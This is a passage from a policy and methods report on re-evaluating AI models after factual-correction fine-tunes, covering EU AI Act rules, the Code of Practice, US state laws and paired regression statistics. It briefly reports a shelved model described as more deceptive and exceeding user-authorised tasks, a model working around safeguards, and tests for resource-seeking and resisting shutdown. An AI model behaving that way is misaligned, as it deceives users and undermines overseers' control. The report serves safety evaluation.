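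Seven months later, Jack Lindsey of Anthropic's interpretability team was less optimistic. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026), he wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is consistent with Kutasov and colleagues' finding that training on narrow cases did not generalize. Together, the two accounts suggest that adding a few hundred refusal examples to a factual correction may protect only refusals of similar requests. Examples that teach the reasons for refusing might protect a wider range of refusals.

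### What the evidence says about factual corrections

*Popular Knowledge Propagates More Errors in LLM Knowledge Updating* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the most direct evidence that correcting one fact can damage others. The researchers built a network of 432,562 facts and fine-tuned four open models to change selected ones, for instance by making Lyon the capital of France. For each change, the training data contained 150 questions and answers about the new "fact" and 500 others to protect the rest of the model's knowledge. They then asked each model questions it had previously answered correctly, about facts up to five links away from the changed one in the network. Pooled across the four models, about 36% of those answers became wrong.

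Fine-tuning was more likely to damage facts whose answers had many connections, such as a well-known country or company, than obscure facts. In one experiment, ordinary fine-tuning caused Qwen 3.5 to start getting 79.8% of the connected facts wrong. The figure fell to 68.0% when the model was also trained to keep its original answers to a small set of questions about popular facts.

These rates are so high that a developer would notice the damage before release. They may also be somewhat inflated, because the scoring required an exact match and could mark a correct answer wrong if it was worded differently. The study tested only facts, not whether refusals or honesty changed.

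In *Knowingly Wrong*, Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues (2026) measured how fine-tuning a model on true or false answers affects its behaviour on unrelated questions. They chose 12 facts that the open model Qwen 3.6 firmly knew, such as that the United Kingdom voted to leave the European Union. For each fact, they fine-tuned one copy of the model on answers that stated the truth and another on answers that stated the opposite. Training on the true answers did not change the rate of misbehaviour on unrelated questions, but training on the false answers could raise it. The false answers contained nothing openly harmful, and a safety filter flagged at most 2.2% of the examples in any set.

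All the copies trained on false answers learned to repeat them, but some still represented the true fact internally. The more strongly a copy represented the true fact, the more it misbehaved, with a correlation of 0.96 on one set of test questions (1 is a perfect correlation). The researchers then wrote training answers that described a coherent world in which Britain had voted to remain. Models trained on such answers accepted the false fact more fully and misbehaved less for 11 of the 12 facts. Training a model to say things it represents as false may therefore make it more dishonest in general.

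In a separate experiment with mathematics problems, misbehaviour rose from 4% to more than 60% of answers as the training answers became more obviously wrong. This seems to conflict with *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, which found that subtle errors did slightly more damage than absurd ones. However, that paper trained models on advice that could hurt someone, while a wrong sum is harmless. Training a model on bad advice may cause misbehaviour in a different way from training it on facts that contradict what it learned earlier.

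Villegas-Suarez and colleagues argue that a model can process a genuine update as a falsehood. If a model firmly represents a drug's maximum dose as 40 mg, training it to output 20 mg contradicts what it has learned, even though 20 mg is now correct. They did not test this case, because the true statements they used were ones the model already represented as true, and they left out recent events, which it did not yet represent as true or false. Testing it would require training a model on true statements that it firmly represents as false, then checking its behaviour on unrelated questions.

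The results also come from only two families of open models and one inexpensive method of fine-tuning. The researchers tested harmful requests for two of the facts, and the models' scores for harmful answers stayed close to zero, with no consistent increase. Their scores for following instructions were about five to eight percentage points lower than those of models trained on the true versions.

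If the argument is right, a developer should train the model on why the dose changed as well as on the new number. The training examples could explain that the authorities reviewed the drug and lowered the maximum on a certain date. The old dose then remains correct for the period before that date, and the model is less likely to treat the new one as false. The developer should also check whether the model uses the new dose in its reasoning, since a model can repeat the number without treating it as true.

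The risk is different in Holmen's case. The model probably learned nothing firm about him that a correction would contradict, so training it to say it doesn't know who he is should cause little conflict of this kind. But training it to stop making things up about anyone could affect the attention heads involved in both fabrication and refusal, so the developer would need to retest refusals even though the correction was only about honesty.

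## Deciding whether an update needs a new evaluation

A developer that trains a model on corrected facts has good reason to test its refusals again, but that reason alone does not create a legal duty. The EU's AI Act applies one test to high-risk systems, such as hiring tools, and different duties to general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT. US state laws and developers' own safety policies set other conditions for a new evaluation, and an update can meet one of these tests but not another.

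### Substantial modification of high-risk systems

Under Article 43(4) of the AI Act, a high-risk system that has been substantially modified needs a new conformity assessment, even if only its current user will go on using it. A conformity assessment is the process by which a provider shows that a system meets the Act's high-risk requirements, including the one on accuracy. Article 3(23) defines a substantial modification as a change made after a system's release that is "not foreseen or planned in the initial conformity assessment" and that either affects the system's compliance with those requirements or changes its intended purpose.

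A provider can therefore avoid a new assessment by planning the change in advance. Article 43(4) exempts systems that continue to learn after release if the provider determined the changes at the time of the first assessment and described them in the technical documentation. Recital 128, part of the Act's preamble, adds that the provider must also have assessed those changes. This exemption does not obviously cover an ordinary correction, in which staff fine-tune a model after a complaint. But such a correction may not need the exemption, because Article 3(23) already excludes any change foreseen in the first assessment, whether or not the system learns by itself. The maker of a dose-calculation tool could describe quarterly dose corrections in its first assessment, with limits on how much other answers may change. US regulators approve similar plans for medical devices.

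If the provider did not plan the change, it has to decide whether the change affects compliance. The Act is inconsistent here, since Article 3(23) applies when compliance "is affected", while the recital refers to a change that "may affect" it. Under the recital, a provider needs a new assessment as soon as there is a risk that the change affects compliance, whereas under the article it first has to find out whether it does, which it can hardly do without testing. Read literally, "affected" could also cover improvements, such as a correction that makes a tool more accurate.

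CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a think-tank paper from a series that received support or input from companies including Apple and Microsoft, applies the definition to a hiring tool. The employer periodically retrains the tool on the latest twelve months of applications, which may shift its accuracy for different demographic groups. In another version, the vendor replaces the general-purpose model inside the tool with a newer one, and the tool's predictions change significantly. CERRE concludes that either change may or may not be substantial, depending on what the first assessment anticipated. Providers therefore have a reason to describe future changes as broadly as they can. A plan that mentioned only "periodic retraining", without setting limits on it, would exempt almost anything.

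Corrections that leave the model's weights unchanged may also need a new evaluation. CERRE's list of changes that may alter a system's risks includes revised instructions and reconfigured filters, as well as fine-tuning and unlearning.

A planned correction can also undermine the evaluation of a different product. CERRE describes a hypothetical hospital where one system estimates each patient's risk before surgery and another monitors patients on the ward afterwards. The ward system uses the risk estimates to set its alarms, with tighter limits for high-risk patients. The maker of the risk system then retrains it on a larger and more recent group of patients, which makes it more accurate for the elderly. This update follows a plan declared in advance, so it is probably not a substantial modification. But the ward system now receives estimates outside the range its maker tested it on, so its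 alarms may become less reliable even though the system itself hasn't changed. Improving the first system's accuracy has weakened the safety evidence for the second, and the definition of substantial modification doesn't cover this effect because it is applied to each system separately.

When a provider does need a new assessment, it can reuse some earlier test results. CERRE cites the Commission's *Blue Guide* to EU product rules, under which a manufacturer doesn't have to repeat tests on aspects that a modification does not affect. This is easy to apply to a machine with a new motor and an old casing. For a fine-tuned model, the provider would first need evidence that the correction had not affected refusals before reusing earlier tests of them.

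The Commission has not settled these questions. William Fry's *EU Publishes Draft Guidelines on Classification of High-Risk AI Systems* (2026) reports that the Commission consulted in May and June 2026 on which systems are high-risk. According to CERRE, the Commission was still preparing its guidelines on substantial modification that June. The high-risk requirements do not apply until December 2027 at the earliest, so no provider has yet had to defend its interpretation of "substantial modification".

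### When later training counts as the same model

Someone who uses ChatGPT to look up Anna Berg's birth year is not using a high-risk system. As CERRE points out, general-purpose systems usually have no initial conformity assessment to compare an update with. The Act regulates the underlying models separately, and for them the question is whether an updated model is still the same model.

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) start a model's lifecycle at its large pre-training run, the first and largest round of training. Any later development by the same provider, before or after release, "forms part of the same model's lifecycle". Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), a law firm's summary, concludes that a provider's own fine-tuning never produces a new model. If OpenAI fine-tuned a model to stop inventing stories about Holmen,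 it would legally still have the same model. The same would be true if it trained the existing weights further on newer data, however differently the model behaved afterwards. Retraining from scratch on corrected data would create a new model.

The provider must still test the model. Under the Act, providers of models with "systemic risk" must assess and reduce risks throughout the lifecycle. The Act presumes that any model trained with more than $10^{25}$ arithmetic operations has systemic risk. The guidelines describe ongoing checks, with more thorough ones at regular intervals and before key decisions. They set out how the Commission will enforce the Act, but only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret it with authority.

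A different rule applies when a customer or another company changes the model. Whoever makes the change becomes the provider of the modified model only if the change is significant. The Commission's indicator of a significant change is that it uses more than a third of the original model's training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used in training.

A factual correction comes nowhere near this. Training compute is roughly proportional to the number of weights multiplied by the amount of training text. The number of weights is the same before and after fine-tuning, so it cancels out:

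$$\frac{C_{\text{update}}}{C_{\text{original}}} \approx \frac{D_{\text{update}}}{D_{\text{original}}}$$

Here $C$ is compute and $D$ is the amount of text, counted in tokens. Suppose a developer trained a model on 15 trillion tokens, and a customer corrects 400 facts using 100 examples of each, at 150 tokens per example. The correction contains 6 million tokens, or one 2.5-millionth of the original training text. It would need 5 trillion tokens to reach a third of the original.

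Yet Betley and colleagues made GPT-4o misbehave on unrelated questions by training it on 6,000 coding examples, fewer than the 40,000 in this correction. The harm came from the content of the examples, which compute doesn't measure. The Commission calls compute "an imperfect proxy" for a model's generality and capabilities, and expects few current modifications to reach the threshold. According to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025), the guidelines give little detail on what else would make a change significant.

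In the Commission's defence, the threshold was designed to decide who is responsible for a modified model, not whether the model needs testing. The guidelines justify it on the grounds that the original provider cannot reasonably foresee how such a large modification will change the risks. This suggests the original provider should account for smaller modifications in its own assessment. It is hard to see how a provider could do this for every customer's corrections, especially after publishing the weights.

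### The EU Code of Practice

The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* gives more detailed instructions on updates. It is part of a voluntary code of practice that providers can sign to show they comply with the Act, and it applies only to models with systemic risk. The independent experts who led the drafting assumed that between 5 and 15 providers would have these duties.

Under Measure 1.2, a developer runs "lighter-touch" evaluations, such as automated tests, at trigger points throughout a model's life. The developer chooses these points and must describe and justify them in its safety framework. The points can depend on time, training compute, development stage, who has access to the model or which tools it can use. If the results are worrying, the developer widens the assessment or carries out a full one.

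A full assessment means identifying the systemic risks, analysing each one, deciding whether they are acceptable and, if they aren't, adding safeguards and starting again. The developer must do this before it first releases the model. In later assessments, it need not repeat parts of earlier ones "that are still appropriate". After a correction to someone's birth year, results on the model's knowledge of chemistry might well still be appropriate, while results on its refusals might not. The chapter has no test for deciding which results are still appropriate.

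Measure 7.6 determines when a released model needs another full assessment. The developer must have reasonable grounds to believe that its justification for accepting the risks "has been materially undermined". The chapter's examples of such grounds include:

- a material change in what the model can do, tends to do or has access to, for instance through further training or new tools
- a material change in how people use the model
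- a serious incident or near miss involving this model or a similar one
- new evidence that the earlier tests were a poor guide to real use, or much better test methods

Some of these can arise without any update, as Anthropic's cybersecurity incidents did.

The tendencies listed in the chapter include the tendency to "hallucinate", or invent things, so training a model to stop making up facts about people changes something the developer is supposed to track. An improvement alone would hardly undermine the case for accepting the risks, but the training could also weaken refusals, which might undermine it.

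If the developer changed the model deliberately, it must complete the full assessment before releasing the change. This can conflict with the GDPR's usual one-month deadline. The chapter suggests giving evaluation teams at least 20 business days (about four weeks) for most systemic risks, which would leave hardly any time to prepare the correction. A temporary filter, which the CNIL accepts, avoids the problem.

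Measure 7.6 also requires a developer to send the EU's AI Office an updated report on its most capable models at least every six months. The developer can skip an update if the model hasn't changed in what it can do, tends to do or has access to, if a more capable model will replace it within a month, or if it counts as "similarly safe or safer".

#### Similarly safe or safer models

Appendix 2 lets a developer compare a model with a safe reference model. The reference must either have been on the market before the chapter's publication or have passed a full assessment, with its report sent to the AI Office. The developer must know enough about it and have no other reason to think its risks unacceptable. For each systemic risk, the new model then has to meet three conditions:

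1. The developer does not reasonably foresee any materially different way in which the harm could come about.
2. On short benchmarks of general and risk-related capabilities, the new model scores no higher than the reference, apart from a negligible margin or minor gains that do not materially raise the risk.
3. The developer knows of no difference in capabilities, tendencies or safeguards that it could reasonably expect to increase the risk materially.

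A developer whose model qualifies does not have to bring in outside evaluators or publish a summary of its report.

Corrected models should often qualify, since learning 400 facts about politicians doesn't make a model better at designing weapons. But the benchmarks measure only capabilities, so a model whose refusals had weakened could score the same as before. The third condition covers tendencies and safeguards, but only differences the developer knows about, and a developer that doesn't retest refusals may not know that they have weakened. The developer could still struggle to argue that the damage was unforeseeable, because Qi and colleagues showed in 2023 that harmless training examples can weaken refusals.

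The appendix requires developers to compare each update with the last version that had a full assessment, except where the reference is an old model that was already on the market. A model does not become a reference merely by being similarly safe. This rule works well for developers that update often, because small changes can add up. Suppose ten successive updates each raise a model's score on a cyberattack benchmark by half a point. Each version looks almost unchanged from its immediate predecessor, but the tenth scores five points higher than the last fully assessed version.

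Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs’*, notes that since August 2, 2026, the Commission has been able to demand documents from providers of general-purpose models, run its own evaluations and request corrective measures. She argues that the Commission still depends on the providers' criteria, including their view of when they have tested enough. GovAI's *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act* finds that providers also have considerable discretion over how they evaluate and report biological risks, and that their methods and baselines differ so much that the results are hard to compare.

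### State laws in the United States

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires a developer to publish a transparency report when it deploys a new frontier model or "a substantially modified version" of an existing one. A large developer's report must also summarize its assessments of catastrophic risk. The law does not define "substantially modified". Each large developer chooses its own criteria for when a modification is big enough to report, but it must publish them in its safety framework and breaks the law if it ignores them.

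SB 53 also regulates disclosure more than testing. It doesn't list evaluations that a developer must repeat after an update, so the report's thoroughness depends on what the company's framework requires. Legislators amended New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, to follow California's law closely, and it gives developers no more precise definition.

Illinois has gone further with SB 315, which the law firm Morrison Foerster (2026) describes in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028. The audits cover developers rather than each model version, and versions change much more often than once a year. A version that a company releases in February and replaces in April may be out of use before the auditor arrives. The auditor could still examine the company's records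 of which updates it tested, which it exempted and why. For small corrections, examining these records would probably be more useful than testing whichever version is current.

### Company policies and the shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

Because SB 53 relies on developers' own criteria, their policies matter legally as well as practically. Early policies tied new tests largely to effective compute, which is training compute adjusted for better algorithms. OpenAI's first framework, from December 2023, called for new tests whenever effective compute more than doubled. Google DeepMind's, from May 2024, set a goal of testing at every sixfold increase and after every three months of fine-tuning progress. Anthropic's October 2024 policy required a comprehensive assessment after a fourfold increase or six months of accumulated improvements.

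Under later policies, the decision depends more directly on capabilities. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) applies to any new or updated deployment that could plausibly reach a capability threshold that existing safeguards do not cover. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* of September 2025 requires a further risk assessment if a later version has meaningful new capabilities or performs materially better. In 2026 Anthropic moved to regular risk reports, which describe the risks from its models as a whole and do not depend on any single update.

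The OpenAI and Google DeepMind triggers would apply to an update that made a model much better at finding software flaws, but probably not to a factual correction that weakened its refusals without changing its abilities. Anthropic could identify such a change in its next scheduled report, but users might have had the corrected model for months by then.

Companies do test for more than their triggers require. In September 2026, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. The company's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of OpenAI's standards in alignment tests (Reuters, 2026, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*). According to the Wall Street Journal, the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within the tasks users had authorised.

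Judging by its number, GPT-6.1 Astra was an incremental version of GPT-6 Astra. Its reported faults were in how it tended to behave, so a policy based only on capabilities or compute might not have required a new evaluation. Unlike with the flattering GPT-4o update, OpenAI had tests for this behaviour and acted on the results. Nothing suggests that factual corrections caused the problem, so the case is evidence that incremental versions can get worse in important ways, but not that accuracy work makes them worse.

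Stopping a release can delay corrections to false statements about people. OpenAI acknowledges in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that stricter requirements are slowing its releases, and GPT-6.2 Astra did not appear until November. If GPT-6.1 Astra had contained such corrections, the people affected would have had to wait for them, unless OpenAI had corrected the older model in some other way.

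### A filter, a fine-tune and a retraining

Suppose the developer of a leading chatbot prepares three updates: a filter that blocks answers containing a complainant's name, a fine-tune on 400 corrected facts, and a retraining on newer data. The same model also runs inside a hiring tool, so the high-risk rules will be relevant once they start to apply.

| Test | Name filter | Fine-tune on 400 facts | Retraining on newer data |
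|---|---|---|---|
| Substantial modification (hiring tool only) | Usually not | Not if planned; otherwise only if it affects compliance or purpose | Probably, unless planned |
| Commission guidelines | Same model | Same model | New model if training starts afresh; otherwise the same |
| Code of Practice | Lighter tests at most, as a rule | Full assessment if there are grounds to think the case for accepting the risks no longer holds | Full assessment before release if it is a new model, and probably if not |
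| SB 53 | No report under any plausible criteria | Depends on the developer's criteria | Report if it is a new frontier model; otherwise depends on the criteria |
| Capability triggers in company policies | No | No, unless abilities rise unexpectedly | Yes, if the model is clearly more capable |

The tests lead to largely the same result for the filter, though the hiring tool shows why "usually" is needed. If an applicant shares the complainant's name and the filter blocks it, the tool may drop that applicant from the shortlist. A correction that is harmless in a chatbot would then affect how accurately and fairly the tool treats applicants.

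They also mostly agree that retraining deserves a thorough evaluation. The exception is further training of the existing weights. The Commission treats the result as the same model, even if the training uses a large amount of new text. This makes little difference to a signatory of the Code, because Measure 7.6 depends on how the model has changed, regardless of whether it legally counts as the same model.

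The real disagreement is over the fine-tune. It does not create a new model under the guidelines, approach any compute threshold or add a dangerous ability. Under SB 53, two developers could make the same correction and only one might have to report it. The Code could require a full assessment, but only if the developer has grounds for concern, which would most likely come from testing the fine-tuned model. Experiments on fine-tuning are a reason to run that test, but they do not show that any particular correction has done damage, so on their own they probably do not make a full assessment necessary.

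A developer could also reach different answers by grouping the same corrections differently. If it released the 400 corrections as 40 small updates, each would look trivial. If it held them until the next retraining, the new model's full assessment would cover them.

### Testing every update or testing in proportion

One argument for evaluating every update is that most of these rules depend on an update's effects, and a developer cannot know the effects of changing a model's weights until it has tested the new version. Another is that small changes add up. *Proportional oversight for AI model updates can boost AI adoption*, The Future Society's study of 143 changelogs, found that updated models were on average 10.2% more accurate on graduate-level questions than at their first release, and 32.3% better at mathematical reasoning. Tests of the first release would have understated what the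 later versions could do.

However, a full evaluation of every update would be very expensive. By The Future Society's count, the leading developers released only a handful of new foundation models in 2024 but updated them hundreds of times. If each evaluation had taken four weeks, most of those updates would have been out of date before release. Requiring full evaluations could even reduce safety. A developer with an urgent fix for a dangerous behaviour would have to leave the dangerous version in use while it tested the fix. Developers would also have a reason to combine many changes into one update, which would make it harder to find out which change had caused a problem.

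The Future Society therefore proposes different levels of scrutiny for different kinds of update. Updates that expand a model's capabilities, add features such as web search or bring the model to new platforms would trigger a comprehensive risk assessment. Minor performance improvements and changes to developer tools would get a simplified assessment or none, and regulators would encourage updates that improve safety. The group also wants developers to publish standard documentation of every change and monitor how updates affect behaviour over time.

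This would save a lot of work, but it classifies an update largely by what the developer meant to do. Correcting 400 facts would count as a minor improvement, so the developer might not test the update. Safety updates might also go untested, although they too can have side effects. Adding web search would get the strictest treatment, which fits the finding by An and colleagues that retrieval can weaken refusals. The Future Society accepts that defining and measuring these changes is the hard part.

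A better rule for corrections would combine the two positions. The developer would run a short, fixed set of automated tests on every update that changes the weights, whatever its purpose. The tests would cover capabilities, refusals, honesty and respect for permissions. If the results differed from those of the last fully evaluated version by more than a margin set in advance, the developer would carry out a larger evaluation. Filters and changed instructions would need only the tests relevant to them. The Code already permits something close to this, because developers choose their own trigger points for lighter tests and must investigate further if the results are concerning. However, it does not require a trigger point at every change to the weights.

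The developer would still choose the tests and the margin. If it allowed refusals to fall by five percentage points before looking further, a fine-tune that lowered them by four would pass, and no one outside the developer would know how close it had come to the limit. Martino Lena proposes a public taxonomy of such decisions, which would make providers' choices visible without dictating them. For a factual correction, the useful entries would be the version the developer used for comparison, the behaviours it retested and the size of change it would accept.

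## Testing an updated model against the previous version

A corrected model's score means little without the previous version's score. If the corrected model refuses 94% of harmful requests, the developer needs to know whether the previous version refused 94% or 99%. The most useful way to test an update is therefore to give both versions the same prompts and examine every case where the outcome differs.

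### The procedure

Before fine-tuning the model on 400 corrected facts, the developer saves a working copy of the whole current system, not just the weights. *RADE* (Abbas, Hassani and Awad, 2026) argues that evaluations should cover the whole deployed system, since an answer may depend on retrieved documents, memory and tools as well as the model. Saved answers are a poor substitute for a working copy, because they can't show how the old version would answer new questions. In Europe, the developer may have to justify keeping the old version, since the CNIL wants anyone holding an earlier version to delete or replace it after a correction. Restricting the old version to internal tests would presumably help justify keeping it.

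The developer then needs a permanent test set. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) recommends a compact "frozen regression suite" that combines core tasks with previously observed failures. The suite runs automatically whenever the model, the prompt templates or the search ranking changes, or the document collection changes substantially. It checks for problems such as new factual errors and weakened refusals, so an answer can be worded differently and still pass. The prompts stay fixed, but the developer has to update the answer key when the facts change. If the key still gives a drug's maximum dose as 40 mg after the authorities have cut it to 20 mg, a model that correctly answers 20 mg will fail the test.

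A permanent test set probably contains nothing about Anna Berg, so the developer also writes new prompts related to each correction. These include reworded questions about her birth year, and questions about her age, her namesake's birth year and facts about other politicians. Some should be about people the model has no information on, to check whether it has become more likely to guess. The developer counts these results separately because many of the changes in them are intended.

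Both versions must run under identical settings, including the instructions, the degree of randomness and the length of reasoning. The server can also matter, since Kaplan found that scores for the same unmodified model varied by up to about three percentage points between servers. If another model judges the answers, that judge must stay the same too. The developer can save all the answers and have one judge score both sets in the same session. Liu's experience with GPT-4o is only weak evidence that a dated version of a judge model can change, but this precaution takes little effort.

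The developer sets the pass limits before seeing any results, because it is easy to justify a drop in performance afterwards. Abbas and colleagues distinguish failures with a price, such as a refund issued in error, from severe ones, such as disclosing sensitive personal data. They set fixed limits on severe failures, and gains elsewhere can't offset a breach. *Multimodal Abstention That Preserves Acquired Correct Answers* (2026) describes earlier work that capped the share of newly failing cases at zero or a set constant. A limit of zero suits a short list of unacceptable answers, such as a claim that a court has banned, but on a large test set random variation alone would cause the model to exceed it.

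### Counting the cases that changed

Suppose the permanent set has 2,000 prompts and the old version passed 1,900 of them.

| | New version passes | New version fails |
|---|---|---|
| Old version passes | 1,870 | 30 |
| Old version fails | 12 | 88 |

Let $n$ be the number of prompts, $b$ the number that newly fail and $c$ the number that newly pass. The drift statistic $D$ is the share of cases whose outcome differs between the versions:

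$$D = \frac{b+c}{n} = \frac{30+12}{2000} = 2.1\%$$

The regression rate is the share of the old version's correct cases that the new version gets wrong, here 30 out of 1,900, or 1.6%. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (Sheng and Lu, 2026) uses this definition. In one of its examples, Qwen 2.5 correctly named the blue whale as the loudest animal on Earth, but its successor chose the howler monkey.

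The overall pass rate has fallen by 0.9 percentage points, from 95.0% to 94.1%. McNemar's test estimates whether chance could explain this. It uses only the 42 changed cases because, as *Where Do Reported Long-Video QA Gains Come From?* (2026) explains, cases on which both versions succeed or both fail carry no information about which is better. If the update made no overall difference, each changed case would be equally likely to go either way, like a coin toss. The test measures how lopsided the split is:

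$$\chi^2 = \frac{(b-c)^2}{b+c} = \frac{18^2}{42} \approx 7.7$$

Chance alone produces a value above 3.84 about 5% of the time, and a value of 7.7 or more about 0.5% of the time. The update has probably made the model worse on this kind of prompt.

Now suppose that 20 cases newly fail and 20 newly pass. McNemar's statistic is zero and the pass rate is still 95%, yet 1% of all cases have regressed. If the new failures are all answers to malware requests and the new passes are all answers to harmless questions that the model used to refuse, the model has become more dangerous. On the malware prompts alone, the statistic would be 20. The developer therefore has to read the changed cases and test each kind of behaviour separately.

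Updates to real models also have large effects in both directions. In *Beyond the Mean*, Cacioli (2026) asked Llama 3 and Llama 3.1 2,000 multiple-choice questions, ten times each. Average accuracy rose by 1.6 points, the net result of reliable improvement on 11.0% of the questions and reliable deterioration on 10.3%. (Another passage in the paper gives higher counts for the same pair, again nearly balanced.) Llama 3.1 improved in economics, law and psychology but got worse in physics.

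Inspecting only the cases most likely to regress would save time, but Sheng and Lu found no reliable way to identify them. They tested signals such as the new model's confidence and the difference between the two models' probabilities on five updates to small open models. Confidence worked best for multiple-choice questions, while comparing the models helped more often with programming and harder mathematics. They also tried sending the riskiest 10% of requests back to the old version. This clearly raised overall accuracy in only one of the three cases they highlight, by 1.8 points. The gains were limited because the old version got some questions wrong that the new one would have answered correctly.

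#### How many prompts the comparison needs

The smallest net change that a paired comparison will usually detect depends on both $D$ and the number of prompts:

$$\text{smallest detectable change} \approx 2.8\sqrt{\frac{D}{n}}$$

The 2.8 corresponds to a 5% risk of a false alarm and 80% power, meaning the test detects a real change of this size four times out of five. With 2,000 prompts and a $D$ of 2.1%, this size is 0.9 points, so the change in the example is close to the smallest its test set can reliably detect. Detecting a change of half a point with the same $D$ would take about 6,600 prompts.

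Evaluators need far fewer prompts if they test both versions on the same ones. Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, reanalysed 40 comparisons between models on a public leaderboard and found that the usual formula for unpaired results required a median of 2.15 times as many prompts as a paired test. Even with pairing, the leaderboard had too few questions to reliably detect the displayed difference in 11 of the 40 comparisons. Similar prompts also provide less information than the same number of unrelated ones. On another benchmark, with 12,032 questions, four of the nine gaps between neighbouring models in the top ten were too small to detect reliably, and six were too small once Kotawala accounted for correlated results on questions about the same subject.

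Pass limits should account for this uncertainty. In the example, the 95% confidence interval for the loss runs from about 0.3 to 1.5 points. A developer whose limit is "a measured loss of no more than one point" would release the update. If the limit were "95% confidence that the loss is below one point", the update would fail, or the developer would have to test more prompts.

### Differences that come from noise

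Models usually choose their words partly at random, so the same version can give different answers to the same problem. *Calculation and rejection diverge in language models tested at known mechanical limits* (2026) includes a retest of unchanged models. In one group of 18 flawed problems, Anthropic's Opus 5 rejected nine on the first run and eight on the second, but it gave the same verdict both times on only 11. $D$ was therefore 39% without any update.

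The developer should therefore run the old version twice and use the resulting $D$ as a baseline. If two runs of the old version differ on 2% of cases, a $D$ of 2.1% after an update is close to what randomness alone would produce. McNemar's test can still detect harm, because random changes tend to be split evenly between the two directions, and the changes in the example are split 30 to 12.

Repeating each prompt also helps identify which cases have really changed. Cacioli compared the ten-run results for Llama with a single run of each model with randomness switched off. The single runs missed 42% of the questions whose success rate had reliably changed, and 25% of the changes they flagged were noise. He estimated that three runs per question would give fairly reliable scores.

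Training also adds randomness. Fraser and colleagues repeated training runs, changing only the random seed, a number that determines things like the order of the examples. In the most extreme case, a small Llama model complied with 73% of 440 unsafe requests with one seed and 82% with another. Repeated tests of one unchanged model also gave different scores, and the spread was generally wider for fine-tuned models than for the originals. Making the answers more random raised the average harmfulness of the Llama models but had no clear effect on the Mistral ones.

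A safety result therefore applies only to the specific weights tested, even if other models were trained the same way. If a developer tests one fine-tuned copy and then repeats the training to produce the release, it has to test the copy it releases.

#### Many tests at once

If a developer runs independent tests on 40 behaviours, each with a 5% false-alarm rate, the chance of at least one false alarm is $1 - 0.95^{40}$, or 87%. The study of flawed problems corrected for its 40 tests with the Holm method, which requires the strongest result to have a p-value below 5% divided by 40, or 0.125%, and then relaxes the threshold for each subsequent result. The 30 to 12 split has a p-value of about 0.5%, so it would not pass if it were the strongest of 40 results.

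However, a strict correction also makes real harm easier to miss, which is usually the worse error in a safety test. The developer could first apply the ordinary threshold, then use new prompts to repeat any test whose result exceeds it. A chance result will usually disappear on the second test.

### The cost of detecting rare failures

Serious failures are often so rare that even a doubling is hard to detect. Suppose an update raises the rate of seriously harmful answers from 0.4% to 0.9%. With $p_1$ and $p_2$ for the two rates, the number of independent prompts needed for each version is approximately

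$$n \approx \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,[\,p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)\,]}{(p_1-p_2)^2} \approx 4{,}050$$

at 5% significance and 80% power. Kaplan gives a similar figure, and warns that the real number is larger if a test asks the same question in several wordings. In his data, the similarity between rewordings multiplied the variance of a comparison by up to three, which could raise the requirement to about 12,000 answers per version.

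A test that finds no failures only puts an upper limit on the failure rate. If a version fails each trial with probability $p$, it gets through 3,000 independent trials without a failure with probability $(1-p)^{3000}$. This falls to 5% when $p$ is about 0.1%, so the developer can be 95% confident only that the failure rate is below about 0.1%. Anthropic reported that Mythos 5.1 worked around its safeguards at a rate below 0.01%. To establish a rate that low before release, a developer would need about 30,000 trials without a failure, and each trial of an agent can take hours.

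### An instrument for detecting shifts in disposition

In his October 2026 study of fine-tuned models, Kaplan mainly tried to measure how precise such comparisons are. He tests a model's "disposition", meaning its stable tendencies, such as refusing dangerous requests or accepting correction. The test has 30 questions about whether the model seeks more resources or influence than its task needs, and 30 about whether it accepts being stopped or modified, each in six wordings. It also includes 35 harmful requests. A separate model classifies the answers.

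Kaplan checked the test by having each version answer every question twice. The difference between the two runs should have been zero. On the resource questions, it averaged 0.6 points across 40 configurations, and the 95% confidence interval excluded zero in two of them, as expected by chance. Kaplan then fine-tuned models on medical advice containing a known share of subtly harmful answers. When that share was 75%, Llama 3.1 gave the unselfish answer 19 points less often than after training on correct advice alone. At 100%, the gap was 31 points. The classifier accounted for only 2% to 16% of the noise, so adding questions would improve precision more than using a better classifier.

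On the resource questions, the test can reliably detect a shift of about three points in a model that almost always gives the unselfish answer. In less consistent models, the smallest detectable shift is about 6.5 to 11 points. For the harmful requests, it is 11 to 23 points. Halving the smallest detectable shift in any of these cases takes four times as many questions. Kaplan's results are also a reason not to rely on a single overall score. In a preliminary run covering seven tendencies, unselfish answers fell by about 18 points, but the combined score showed no detectable change.

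Very little reasoning is enough to hide a shift from this test. In Qwen 3.5 trained on the 75% harmful mix, a 21-point shift shrank to about five points after the model wrote 256 tokens of reasoning. Kaplan therefore recommends testing with reasoning both on and off. He deliberately caused the shifts in two small open models, so it is unknown how well the test would work on a developer's own updates. An ordinary factual correction would probably cause a smaller shift than training on thousands of harmful answers, possibly one too small to detect with 30 questions.

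### One correct answer or consistently correct answers

Two versions of a model can have the same average score but differ in how consistently they get each case right. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) tested 18 models on 544 prompts that people find easy, such as counting the coffee mugs in a picture that have no steam. The prompts come in families of four closely related tasks. Each family is based on a question that at least one of five leading models got wrong at least once in four tries, so the test concentrates on known weaknesses.

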